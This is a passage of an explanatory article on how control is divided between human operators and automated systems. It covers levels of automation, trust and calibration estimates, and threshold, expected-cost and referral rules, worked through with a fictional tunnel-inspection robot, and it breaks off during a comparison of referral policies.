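# Allocating autonomy between human operators and automated systems

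## The operator, the machine and the system that divides control between them

Automation can now do part or all of many jobs that people once did alone, such as flying an aircraft, steering a boat or restarting a failed computer service. Engineers call the problem of dividing this work between people and machines function allocation. For a long time, designers assigned each job to a person or a machine in advance, and the division did not change. Some newer systems divide control during the task, based on estimates of how well the person and the machine will each cope with what comes next.

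Such an arrangement involves three roles. The *operator* is the person who carries out the task, with varying control over it. The *machine* is automation that can do some or all of that task. The *allocator* is an automated decision-support system that sets or recommends how control is divided between them. The machine and the allocator may run on the same computer, but they can fail separately. For example, a machine that generally drives well is little help if the allocator keeps assigning it the stretches it drives badly.

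Usually a second person, the *supervisor*, makes the same allocation decision as the allocator or reviews it, which provides a human choice to compare with the automated one. In some studies the operator and the supervisor are the same person. An *override* is a human decision that replaces the level the allocator chose.

In a fictional example, a wheeled robot inspects the service tunnels under a chemical plant while an operator follows on camera from a control room. Before each segment of the route, the allocator chooses one of three levels of autonomy. At the *manual* level, the operator drives. At the *approval* level, the machine plans a path and drives it once the operator approves. At the *veto* level, the machine announces its path and drives it unless the operator stops it. The best level for a segment depends on the costs of collisions, delays and the operator's time.

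### Levels and stages of automation

The three levels belong to a longer and much older scale. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a person and a computer could share the work of running remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Their ten-level scale became the standard reference for later writers. The table paraphrases the version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) and applies it to a moment when a fallen bracket blocks part of the tunnel and the robot can pass on the left, pass on the right or turn back.

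| Level | What the machine does | At the fallen bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator studies the picture, chooses and steers |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows left, right and turn back |
| 3 | Shortens the list | The screen shows left and right |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The screen shows left |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation after approval | The robot goes left when the operator presses a button |
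| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The robot goes left after ten seconds without an objection |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The robot goes left and a message follows |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | The operator learns of the detour by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it judges a report necessary | The operator may or may not learn of the detour |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The operator has no part in the detour |

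In the example, manual control is level 1, approval is level 5 and veto is level 6. Approval and veto differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator has left the room, a robot at level 5 waits at the bracket, while a robot at level 6 drives on.

Scales of this kind nearly always measure the machine's autonomy. The more the machine may do without a human decision, the less autonomy the operator has, so the manual level gives the operator the most autonomy and the veto level the least. In a paper, "higher level of autonomy" may refer to either the machine or the operator, so it is worth checking which.

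Some scales have fewer than ten levels. Carmakers use six, numbered 0 to 5, and *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposed a matching six for satellites, partly so that engineers could explain the technology to lawmakers and the public. A more substantial revision came from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which allows a different level for each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

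At the bracket, a laser scanner might detect the obstacle unaided, which is a high level of automation for acquiring information. Software might then calculate that the gap on the left is 20 centimetres wider than the robot, which is a high level for analysis. The operator could still make the decision before the machine does the driving. A single automation level for the whole episode would omit most of these differences between stages.

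Automating the early stages can affect a decision even when the operator has full authority to make it, because the machine may select the information the operator sees. The National Research Council's 1998 report had already separated information from decision, and it included filtering among the things that automation can do to information. For example, a display can dim or omit aircraft that a controller probably does not need to see.

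*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a small study of control interfaces for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats, fits the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues. The researchers built two interfaces. In one, the machine proposed tasks and the human chose among them; in the other, the human set goals and the machine generated and executed the tasks. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario whose time pressure rose in three steps, and neither interface was better throughout. The researchers then built a mixed version, with more automation for observing and interpreting and less for deciding and for safety-critical action, and showed it to two other experts. The experts' preferred level of automation depended on the stage and the circumstances, though four people are too few to establish much.

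### From fixed lists to allocation that changes

In 1951 a National Research Council committee, preparing for a national air traffic control system in the United States, listed what people do better and what machines do better. The list is the best-known early guide to dividing work between them, and is often named after Paul Fitts, the psychologist who edited the committee's report. It credits machines with greater speed, more consistent repetition and better literal recall, and people with better inductive reasoning and a greater ability to cope with noise and variation in what they perceive. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reprints the list.

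Critics objected that the list treats people and machines as interchangeable parts and encourages engineers to look for places where one can replace the other. A general strength may also not be a strength in a particular case. Cummings gives the example of automated route planning software, which usually finds the fastest path but may have no information about an accident or bad weather along the way, so its path may be poor or impossible to follow. The operator's performance also varies, and a person who drives the robot well at nine in the morning may drive it badly at the end of a shift or while a second alarm is sounding.

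*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes how researchers later proposed software that would shift responsibility between person and machine during the work. The software was meant for tasks that either could do, as opposed to those that only a person or only a machine could do. According to the abstract of *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), researchers had traditionally treated allocation as a choice between human and machine, but had more recently turned to intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and aware of the situation.

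Four arrangements now need separate names, according to who may change the level:

- In *fixed* allocation nobody changes it during the task.
- In *adaptable* allocation the person changes it.
- In *adaptive* allocation the system changes it, often, as Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) observe, without explicit instructions from the user.
- In a *mixed-initiative* arrangement either of them may change it.

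The meanings of these terms vary somewhat across the literature. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses "flexible autonomy" for both adaptable and adaptive approaches. Mixed initiative is also easy to confuse with a high degree of automation. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covered 36 papers on mixed-initiative tools for exploring data, and in 20 of them the software did no more than offer the user a few options.

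The tunnel robot's allocation is adaptive if the allocator's choice is final, and mixed-initiative if a supervisor may override it. If the allocator only recommends a level of autonomy and waits for a person to confirm it, the task of allocation is itself automated at level 5 of the ten-level scale.

An allocator also works within limits it did not set. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) distinguishes the allocation of authority at run time from the structural constraints on authority. The naval design of van Tuijn and colleagues includes a structural constraint. Planners can lock a critical task to human-approved execution before the mission, and nothing can switch it to autonomous execution during the mission. In the tunnels, the plant's managers might rule out the veto level for any segment beside a pressurised pipe.

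*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled experiments and quasi-experiments published between 2000 and 2025 in industrially relevant settings. Adaptive automation, which changes the allocation during the task, reliably reduced operators' workload and moderately improved task performance. These results are decent support for adaptive allocation in general, but they do not show whether a particular allocator picks the right level at a particular moment, which is harder to establish.

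### The objection to levels

Some researchers would rather drop levels. In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating how to define levels of autonomy. After several organisations briefed them on how such definitions could guide new designs, the task force's members unanimously concluded that the definitions had no bearing on the real problems. They pointed out that a mission contains many functions that change and overlap in time. Each function can be divided differently between human and computer, so a single level for a whole vehicle describes none of them well.

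Bradshaw and colleagues endorsed the recommendation and argued further that "autonomy" conflates two properties. *Self-sufficiency* is a machine's capability to manage by itself. *Self-directedness* is its freedom from outside control, which is a matter of authority. Either can be high while the other is low. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them do. Failure would have been so expensive that a sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail. A machine with wide freedom in a situation beyond its abilities is the reverse case. Neither machine has a clear place on a scale that runs from "less autonomous" to "more autonomous".

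They also object that levels hide interdependence. Automating part of a task changes the work left to the operator. When the tunnel robot moves from manual to approval, the operator stops steering and starts checking plans, which requires knowing what the machine detected and why its plan uses the left side. The operators of two level 5 robots would have very different jobs if one robot showed the reasons for its plan and the other showed only a button.

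In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can fail to match what happens in real ones. This counts against levels as a theory of human performance, but less against using them to record who may do what, which is what an allocator needs them for.

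Cummings concedes that levels are imperfect and says they were never meant as rigid design criteria, but defends them as a language in which engineers can compare designs. Levels are easier to defend when they are defined more tightly. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software that helps to run large online services. It assigned each system a level according to the strongest action the system takes without a new human decision, and it recorded capability separately. Of the 22 systems based on language models that it audited, 14 only gave advice, six chose their own diagnostic queries but could change nothing, and two could alter the running service within tight limits. A system in the second group may diagnose faults very well but have no authority to repair them, while a crude controller may have authority to carry out one repair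 that somebody approved in advance. The survey's scheme can classify both without confusing capability with authority.

The same definition can be put in terms of sets, much as *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) defines each level by the actions available to the automation. Write *A* for the set of things the robot's machine may do on a segment without a new human decision:

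- manual: *A* = {show sensor data}
- approval: *A* = {show sensor data, propose a path}
- veto: *A* = {show sensor data, propose a path, drive it}

Each set contains the one before it, so the three levels can be ranked by authority. The ranking does not indicate how well the machine drives. Not every scheme can be ranked this way. If one level let the machine drive but not operate the camera arm, and another let it operate the arm but not drive, neither would be higher.

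The test also identifies misleading labels. In the mode that van Tuijn and colleagues call "human-approved execution", the boat can act after explicit approval or after a visible countdown runs out. In the second case it acts without a new human decision, so by this test the mode belongs with veto. A supervisor who relied on the label could easily misjudge how much control the operator had.

The objection is partly right, because a set of permitted actions does not show whether the operator understands the machine or whether the two coordinate well. A level also makes sense only for one function at a time. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) takes a similar view, recasting a level of automation as a pattern of roles and authorizations attached to tasks. In the tunnels, the level therefore covers driving on one segment, and the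 camera, the gas sensor and the written report would each need their own.

### Trust, reliance and agreement

Three further terms describe how people respond to such a system. *Trust* is a person's attitude that another agent will help achieve a goal under uncertainty. *Reliance* is the behaviour of letting the other agent do the work or acting on its output. *Agreement* is the share of cases in which supervisor and allocator choose the same level, sometimes corrected for chance matches.

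Operators' reliance on a machine often doesn't match their trust in it. One operator may leave the robot at the veto level because three other screens need attention, while another, bored on a dull shift, may take control from a machine that seems sound. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) therefore measured trust by asking people about it, to capture more than reliance can show.

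*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) points to models of automation's trust in humans as well as the more familiar models of human trust in automation. *Machine trust*, in this sense, is a number the allocator computes from data to estimate how dependable an operator is on a given task. It has little in common with trust as a human attitude.

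## Estimating what the operator and the machine can each do

To choose a level of autonomy for the next tunnel segment, the allocator has to predict from indirect evidence how well the operator and the machine would each drive it.

A forecast of what the operator can do covers both capability, meaning the skills a person has, and capacity, which rises and falls with things like fatigue and workload. Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*. A skilled operator at the end of a night shift has high capability but low capacity. Past results mostly reveal capability, while workload and physiological measures provide evidence about capacity. Capacity is the main input to some allocators, including the US Air Force's Autonomous Manager.

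### Six kinds of signal

| Signal | What it measures | How fast it responds | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent task performance | Successes, errors and times on past segments | Slowly, with one result per segment | Easy segments flatter whoever drove them |
| Control inputs | Smoothness and frequency of the operator's commands | Within seconds | Few commands may mean confusion, or a machine that is doing most of the driving |
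| Workload measures | Effort, from a questionnaire or a second task | After the task for a questionnaire, sooner for a second task | Ratings may barely change, and a second task adds to the load |
| Physiology | Bodily signs of effort, such as heart rate or pupil size | From about a second to a minute | Heat, movement and lighting change the same readings |
| Environment | Obstacles, slope, water, quality of the radio link | At once, and often ahead of the robot | The same terrain may be hard for one party and easy for the other |
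| Machine's confidence | The machine's own estimate that it will succeed | At once, before the segment starts | It can stay high in conditions the machine handles badly |

Past performance is the most direct of the six, because the allocator is trying to predict success on a segment. It is also easy to misread, because the allocator's earlier choices determined who drove which segments. Suppose the operator has succeeded on 30 of 40 flooded segments and all 10 dry ones, while the machine has succeeded on 6 of 10 flooded segments and 38 of 40 dry ones. The operator has the better record on both flooded segments (75% against 60%) and dry ones (100% against 95%), but a lower overall success rate (80% against 88%). An allocator that compared only the overall rates would wrongly choose the machine for both kinds of segment.

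Physiological readings depend on many things besides effort, so it makes sense to combine them with other evidence. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, used physiological and behavioural data together to classify operators' mental workload.

The difficulty of terrain depends partly on whether the operator or the robot is driving. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely driven ground robots, points out that the robot judges the ground from its own sensors on the spot, while the operator judges it from a delayed and incomplete picture on a screen. Standing water could look impassable on camera even though the laser scanner shows it is only a few millimetres deep. The allocator therefore needs separate difficulty ratings for the operator and the robot on each segment.

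### Predicting when the level changes

One way to find out which signals matter is to let people change the level of autonomy and see what predicts the changes. *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation* (Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues, 2021) did this with a powered wheelchair. Sixteen people without motor impairments, eight women and eight men aged 21 to 37, drove it through six obstacle courses that combined a doorway, a ramp, a narrow straight, a tight turn and a moving obstacle. To add to their workload, the study also had them respond to malfunctions on gauges shown on a tablet.

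The wheelchair had three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, it followed the joystick. At the middle level, software blocked commands that would cause a collision. At the highest, the wheelchair blended the joystick command equally with the command from an obstacle-avoidance planner.

Participants could ask aloud for more or less assistance, and an experimenter then changed the level. A safety rule also raised the level after the nearest obstacle had been less than 65 centimetres away for three seconds, and lowered it after the nearest obstacle had been more than 75 centimetres away for three seconds. Participants' requests took precedence. Participants and the rule together triggered 1,044 shift requests, about 11 per trial.

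The researchers then trained models to predict whether the level would go up, go down or stay the same. They designed five features for the purpose:

- Two came from the human: the smoothness of the joystick commands and their frequency.
- Two came from the interaction between human and robot: the gap between the joystick command and the planner's command at that instant, and the gap between the paths that the two would follow if they continued.
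- One came from the environment: the distance to the nearest obstacle.

They also trained neural networks on the raw signals instead of these features. The table gives the accuracy of the best model of each kind, measured so that the very common "no shift" cases don't dominate the score. Chance was 45.9%.

| Signals | Best model with designed features | Best neural network with raw signals |
|---|---|---|
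| Human only | 59.2% | 59.5% |
| Interaction | 85.4% | 58.6% |
| Human, interaction and environment | 91.9% | 86.0% |

The interaction features were by far the more informative of the two streams tested alone. A growing gap between what the person commands and what the planner would command is a good sign that the level is about to change. The neural networks had the same two sets of commands but did much worse, so they apparently failed to learn to compare them.

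The experiment also shows some weaknesses in the other signals. People sent fewer commands at higher levels of assistance, so the command rate could be interpreted only if the current level was known, and the researchers trained separate models for each level. On a workload questionnaire given after each trial, average difficulty was 28.9 on a scale from 0 to 42 and varied by only about one point between courses.

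The experiment does not establish that interaction is more informative than the environment, because no model used the environment alone. The safety rule acted on obstacle distance, so a model that receives this distance can partly reconstruct the rule. A model might also do this indirectly from the interaction features, since an obstacle-avoidance planner probably differs most from the joystick input near obstacles. The accuracy figures also combine people's requests with the rule's, so 85.4% does not measure how well the model predicts people.

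Shifts are also rare, occurring in only 0.5% of the examples in the original data. If a model were right 85% of the time both when there was a shift and when there wasn't, then in 1,000 examples with five shifts it would catch about four and raise about 149 false alarms, so an allocator that acted on every prediction would be very hard to work with.

The bigger limitation is that the labels recorded changes in level but not whether those changes helped. A model trained on people's shifts learns their habits, which may not lead to the best level. If the tunnel operators always insist on manual control in flooded segments, a model trained on their choices will assign manual control there, even if the machine would have had fewer collisions. It would also score very well when tested against the same operators' choices. Learning the best level requires results from different levels on comparable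 segments.

### How expertise changes the signals

Habits also differ from one operator to another. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel maps by itself. On each map the robot ran into difficulty, usually by getting stuck, at a point the researchers had chosen. Participants could intervene once per map by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording up to the moment they intervened. The researchers then continued the simulation from each waypoint and measured how much ground the robot covered.

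Afterwards, the researchers used a background survey to sort the participants into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators. Novices intervened earliest. The other two groups waited until closer to the designed failure, which the researchers timed from when the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. Several participants said they had held back because the robot might recover by itself.

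Waiting seems to have helped. The robot covered more ground after experienced or intermediate operators intervened than after novices did, or when no one intervened. There was no significant difference between a novice's help and leaving the robot alone (p = 0.13). On one map the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble there until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

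Nineteen participants also rated their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10. Novices, the least effective group, averaged 7.0, while experienced operators averaged 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. An allocator that relied only on these ratings would have ranked novices highest.

The numbers are rough because there were only five experienced operators. The statistical tests also appear to treat the 108 runs as independent (they have 96 residual degrees of freedom), although each person contributed four runs. This probably makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

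Still, an allocator that relies on control inputs could easily take an early intervention as a sign of an alert operator, when in this study it was more typical of a novice. Feng and colleagues likewise describe novices as more conservative under uncertainty. Jiang and colleagues suggest that robots could estimate expertise from an operator's behaviour during the work. To do that well, an allocator would need to record when each intervention came and what happened after it.

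### Machine trust

In *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021) define machine trust, which they call "artificial trust", as the probability that an agent will succeed at a particular task. They estimate it from the agent's past successes and failures.

In their model, each task has a requirement between 0 and 1 for every skill it involves, and each agent has a capability on the same scale. The allocator does not know the operator's capability. It assumes that the capability lies somewhere between a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u*, with every value in between equally likely. For a task with requirement *r*, machine trust is then the chance that capability exceeds the requirement:

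- if *r* is at or below *l*, trust = 1
- if *r* is between *l* and *u*, trust = (*u* − *r*) / (*u* − *l*)
- if *r* is at or above *u*, trust = 0

At the start, *l* is 0 and *u* is 1. A success on a task inside the range raises *l* to that task's requirement, and a failure inside the range lowers *u* to it. A success above *u* raises *u*, and a failure below *l* lowers *l*, so surprises widen the range.

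Suppose earlier segments have left the tunnel operator with bounds of 0.4 and 0.8 for driving, and the next segment has a tight bend that requires 0.6. Trust is (0.8 − 0.6) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5. The operator gets round the bend, so the lower bound rises to 0.6. Trust then rises from 0.25 to 0.5 for a harder segment that requires 0.7, and from 0.75 to 1 for an easier one that requires 0.5.

One success has made the allocator certain that the operator can handle the easier segment, which is more confidence than one success justifies. The rule also behaves oddly after an unexpected result. If the operator now fails the segment that requires 0.5, the lower bound drops to 0.5, but the formula still gives a trust of 1 for repeating that segment. A second failure there lowers the upper bound from 0.8 to 0.5, so trust for any harder segment falls to 0. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues also give a steadier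 method, which picks the bounds that best fit the success rates over the agent's whole history.

When a task needs several skills, the model assumes the skills are independent and multiplies their trust values. Trust of 0.5 for driving and 0.8 for working the camera arm gives 0.4 for a segment that needs both. A failure on such a segment does not show which skill was lacking, and Ali and colleagues note that this can slow the estimate or push it to the wrong value.

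The simulation of the steadier method had one human, one robot, two skills and 500 tasks, and was run ten times. Learning was measured as the sum of the two bounds' distances from the human's real capability, which starts at 1. For the first skill, the median sum was 0.57 after the human had done five tasks, 0.25 after ten, 0.14 after twenty and 0.12 after forty. Most of the learning happened in the human's first twenty or so tasks, under the convenient assumption that the human's capability never changed.

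An early failure on an easy task can leave the estimate of the operator's ability too low. The allocator then gives the work to the robot, and the operator gets no chance to show that the estimate is wrong. An estimate that is too high should be easier to correct, because the operator gets more work and the failures then show up. An allocator could guard against underestimates by sometimes giving the operator a segment it would otherwise give to the robot, where a mistake would do little harm.

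The simulation also included a rival method that starts from fixed capability values. When Ali and colleagues set both of its values for the human 0.1 too high, the human's median success rate fell from 72% to 67%. The team's median success rate stayed at 79%, partly because the human was now failing tasks that the method would otherwise have discarded, and discarded tasks also counted as failures. The simulation had no penalty for failure beyond the wasted cost, so the same overestimate could matter far more in a chemical plant.

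The evidence for machine trust is limited. In their main experiment, with 284 online participants, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested how well the model predicted people's trust in an automated vehicle. They tested a robot's trust in a human only in simulation. The wider field is also young. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from 2013 to 2023 and found 101 papers with both a mathematical trust model and an experiment to validate it. That count includes models of human trust in robots.

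A capability estimate also leaves out whether the operator will do the task. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, treat willingness as a separate part of a machine's trust in a person, since people may avoid a task they dislike or choose one that is closer. They add that there is no ground truth for a person's trustworthiness, and propose judging such models by team performance and by people's satisfaction and trust. This seems right for willingness, but for competence an allocator can at least compare its predictions with the results.

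### Calibration

That comparison tests *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. If a calibrated machine assigns a 90% chance of success to each of 100 segments, it will complete about 90 of them. Ali and colleagues avoided the problem on the machine's side by assuming that the robot's estimates of its own capabilities were exact, but real machines' estimates often aren't.

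Suppose a shift has 100 segments, 60 dry and 40 flooded. The allocator correctly estimates that the operator succeeds 85% of the time on both kinds, and gives each segment to whichever driver has the higher estimated success rate.

| Segments | Operator's real success rate | Machine's real success rate | Machine's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 dry | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| 40 flooded | 85% | 60% | 90% |

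The machine's confidence is above 85% everywhere, so the machine drives all 100 segments. It completes 57 dry ones and 24 flooded ones, 81 in total. The operator would have completed 34 of the flooded ones, so the best division, with the machine driving the dry segments and the operator the flooded ones, completes 91. The operator alone would have completed 85, so adding the machine and the allocator made the result worse in this case.

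Lowering all of the machine's confidence estimates by the same amount corrects their average but gives up the machine's real advantage on dry segments. The machine's average confidence is 93% and its real success rate is 81%, so the allocator would subtract 12 points from every estimate, leaving 83% for dry segments and 78% for flooded ones. Both are below the operator's 85%, so the operator drives every segment and the total is 85, up from 81.

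*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) summarises three terms from the trust researchers Lee and See that also apply to an allocator's estimates. *Calibration* is whether trust matches a system's real capabilities, *resolution* is how much trust changes when those capabilities change, and *specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular situation. The machine's confidence has poor resolution because it drops by only five points between dry and flooded segments, while its success rate drops by 35. No flat correction can fix that, so the allocator has to check calibration separately for each condition that matters.

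Such checks need a lot of data. A machine with a true success rate of 90% will complete 16 or fewer of 20 segments about 13% of the time, so a record of 16 out of 20 is weak evidence of overconfidence. Flooded segments may be uncommon, and flooded segments with a poor radio link even rarer.

The estimate of the operator's ability needs the same care. If the machine's confidence for flooded segments were correctly set at 60% but the allocator underestimated the operator at 55%, it would still assign all 40 segments to the machine, and the plant would lose the same ten segments as before.

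## Rules for choosing the level of autonomy

The allocator needs a rule for choosing a level of autonomy based on its estimates of how well the operator and the machine would each perform. The simplest rules change the level when performance falls below a set threshold.

### Threshold rules

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes a threshold rule for switching control of a robot that could drive itself or be driven by an operator. A planner calculated how fast the robot should have been approaching its goal, and the error was the difference between that speed and the actual one. Software smoothed the error over time to filter out noise. When the smoothed error passed a limit, control switched from the operator to the robot or from the robot to the operator.

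The researchers chose the limit and the amount of smoothing by replaying recordings of an earlier experiment, then tried the rule in a small pilot. The rule changed the level so often that they judged it intrusive and impractical. They replaced it with rules that experts wrote in fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "the error is large" can be partly true.

Noise can cause this kind of rapid switching. If control of the tunnel robot changes hands whenever the error passes 0.5 metres per second, readings of 0.48, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.53 will switch control back and forth, although the driving has hardly varied. Engineers usually deal with this through *hysteresis*, using one limit for changing the level and another for changing it back. In *Barrier Pairs for Safety Control of Uncertain Output Feedback Systems* (2022), a safety controller takes over when a measure of danger reaches an upper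 limit, and gives control back only after the measure drops below a lower one. The safety rule on the wheelchair that Miller and colleagues studied also had two limits.

Hysteresis doesn't help much on terrain that is hard for both the operator and the machine, because this kind of threshold rule depends only on the performance of whichever is driving. On a segment where both do badly, control switches back and forth between them until the robot is through. To avoid this, the allocator has to compare how the two would do on the same segment.

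### The expected-cost rule

One way to make the comparison is to give every level an expected cost for the coming segment:

expected cost = probability of an error × cost of an error + cost of the operator's attention

The allocator then picks the level with the lowest total. In the tunnels, an error such as scraping a wall and having to stop has an assumed penalty of 100 units.

| Workload | Level | Error rate | Expected cost of errors | Cost of attention | Total |
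|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Manual | 4% | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Low | Approval | 3% | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Low | Veto | 8% | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| High | Manual | 12% | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| High | Approval | 9% | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| High | Veto | 8.5% | 8.5 | 1 | 9.5 |

Approval works best at low workload, when the operator has time to catch the machine's bad plans. A busy operator checks plans less carefully, so the error rate at the approval level triples, and each check also takes attention away from other tasks. At the veto level, the machine does nearly everything, so the error rate hardly changes as workload rises. Veto therefore becomes the best choice at high workload, even though the machine itself hasn't improved.

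A threshold rule with a 10% limit on errors would keep the robot at the approval level when workload is high, because the error rate there is 9%. The cost would be 13 per segment, compared with 9.5 at another level.

At low workload, approval has an error rate five percentage points lower than veto but takes 1.5 more units of attention, so it is the better choice only if avoiding an error is worth more than 30 units of attention. At high workload, veto has the lowest error rate and takes the least attention, so it is the best choice however serious an error is.

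At high workload, veto is still only 3.5 units better than approval. If its true error rate were above 12% instead of 8.5%, approval would be better. That margin is small, given that the machine in the earlier calibration example overestimated its success on flooded segments by 30 percentage points.

A single figure for the cost of an error can also leave out rare disasters. Suppose one veto error in a hundred damages a pipe and costs 10,000, and that an operator at the approval level would always catch the plan that caused the damage. The average veto error then costs 199, and veto's total at high workload rises from 9.5 to 17.9, above approval's 13. The plant can include such accidents in the costs if it can estimate how often they happen. If it can't, it is probably safer to forbid veto beside the pipes and let the allocator choose between the other two levels.

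### The cost of switching

When the level of autonomy changes, the operator needs time to work out what the robot is doing and may make mistakes meanwhile. The allocator should therefore switch levels only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay and the risk of mistakes.

When workload rises and the robot is at the approval level, moving to veto reduces the loss by 3.5 per segment. If each change of level adds 5 to the loss, the move is worthwhile only if the busy spell lasts at least two segments, for a reduction of 7. Moving to veto and back adds 10, so the spell must last at least three segments to justify both changes. The allocator therefore needs a forecast of how long the busy spell will last as well as a measure of the current workload.

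A switching cost also produces hysteresis without anyone choosing the two limits by hand. Let *w* run from 0 at low workload to 1 at high workload, and assume that costs change in a straight line between the two. Approval then costs 5 + 8*w* and veto costs 8.5 + *w*, so they are equal at *w* = 0.5. If a change costs 1 and the allocator looks one segment ahead:

- it moves from approval to veto when 7*w* − 3.5 > 1, which means *w* above about 0.64
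- it moves from veto to approval when 3.5 − 7*w* > 1, which means *w* below about 0.36

Between 0.36 and 0.64 the robot keeps whichever level it already has. A higher switching cost widens the gap.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) extends this reasoning to a whole mission that either a human or a machine can control. Its method works backwards from the end of the mission and calculates, at each step, the expected future cost with each of them in control. When the human is in control, the two switch to machine control only if this reduces the expected future cost by more than the human's and the machine's switching costs combined.

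When the machine is in control, there are two ways to get the human back. The human can override the machine, which in the model happens only with probability *p*, or the machine can request a handover that the human accepts. The expected savings, compared with leaving the machine in control, are:

- override: *pD* − *h*
- agreed handover: *D* − *h* − *a*

With *D* = 10, *h* = 2 and *a* = 3, an agreed handover saves 5. An override saves 7 if *p* is 0.9 but only 3 if *p* is 0.5. It therefore makes sense to let an alert operator step in unprompted, but the machine should ask a tired or overly trusting operator to take over.

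For linear systems with quadratic costs, the rule has an exact solution that a computer can calculate in advance. Other systems need approximations, and the computation grows quickly with the number of variables. The rule achieved a lower cost than constant human or machine control when holding a quadrotor drone at the right altitude, but that is a fairly modest test for a switching rule. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating *p* from observed interventions. They leave calibration against real operators to future work, although an allocator that set *p* too high would wait for overrides that didn't come.

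### When the allocation itself adds to the workload

The rules so far take the operator's workload as given, but the allocator also adds to it. When an operator watches several robots, each extra segment the allocator assigns to the operator leaves less time for the rest. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) builds this effect into the allocation rule and tests the rule on people.

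In their model, a machine examines a batch of objects, each either hostile or harmless, and refers some of them to an operator for a final decision. It classifies the others itself. The operator's rates of missed threats and false alarms depend on how many objects the machine refers. In the experiment a missed threat cost 12 and a false alarm cost 8. If the machine gives an object a probability *p* of being hostile, the expected costs are:

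- if the machine decides: 12*p* for calling it harmless or 8(1 − *p*) for calling it hostile, whichever is smaller
- if the operator decides: 12*p* × miss rate + 8(1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

The *referral index* is the machine's expected cost minus the operator's, which is the expected saving from referring that object to the operator. The model can add a fixed amount to the operator's cost for the staff time a referral takes, but the experiment set this amount to zero.

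The table compares two operators. The first follows the study's decision procedure correctly, missing 13% of threats and raising false alarms on 4.6% of harmless objects. The second is overloaded and misses 30% of threats, with false alarms on 20% of harmless objects. The second operator's rates are invented here for illustration.

| Machine's probability that the object is hostile | Machine's cost | Index with the careful operator | Index with the overloaded operator |
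|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.8 | 3.96 | 2.40 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.17 | −1.10 |

The doubtful object is worth referring to the operator whether or not the operator has time to spare. The object that is almost certainly harmless is worth referring only if the operator has time, and even then the benefit is tiny.

To choose a batch of referrals, the machine calculates every object's index at each possible load, using the operator's error rates at that load. For each load, it selects the objects with the highest indices and adds up those indices. It then picks the load with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues prove that this gives the lowest expected cost in their model. The method requires only the operator's two error rates at each load, not a theory of how the operator thinks.

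Those rates come from an experiment with a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on objects to see details such as speed, altitude and origin, and followed a printed decision tree to classify them. In each of 24 two-minute rounds, they received 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects. The software classified any leftover objects at random. The results came within 0.1 of the predictions of a simple model in which people take 12 seconds per object, so they finish ten per round and leave the rest to chance.

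A separate group then worked under two referral policies. The machine used a cruder decision tree that caught 81% of hostile objects and raised false alarms on 18% of harmless ones. There were 12 batches of 30 objects, and each participant handled the referrals from every batch under both policies:

- The optimal policy used the referral index. Its load varied but rarely exceeded nine objects.
- The blind policy referred seven objects per round, chosen at random.

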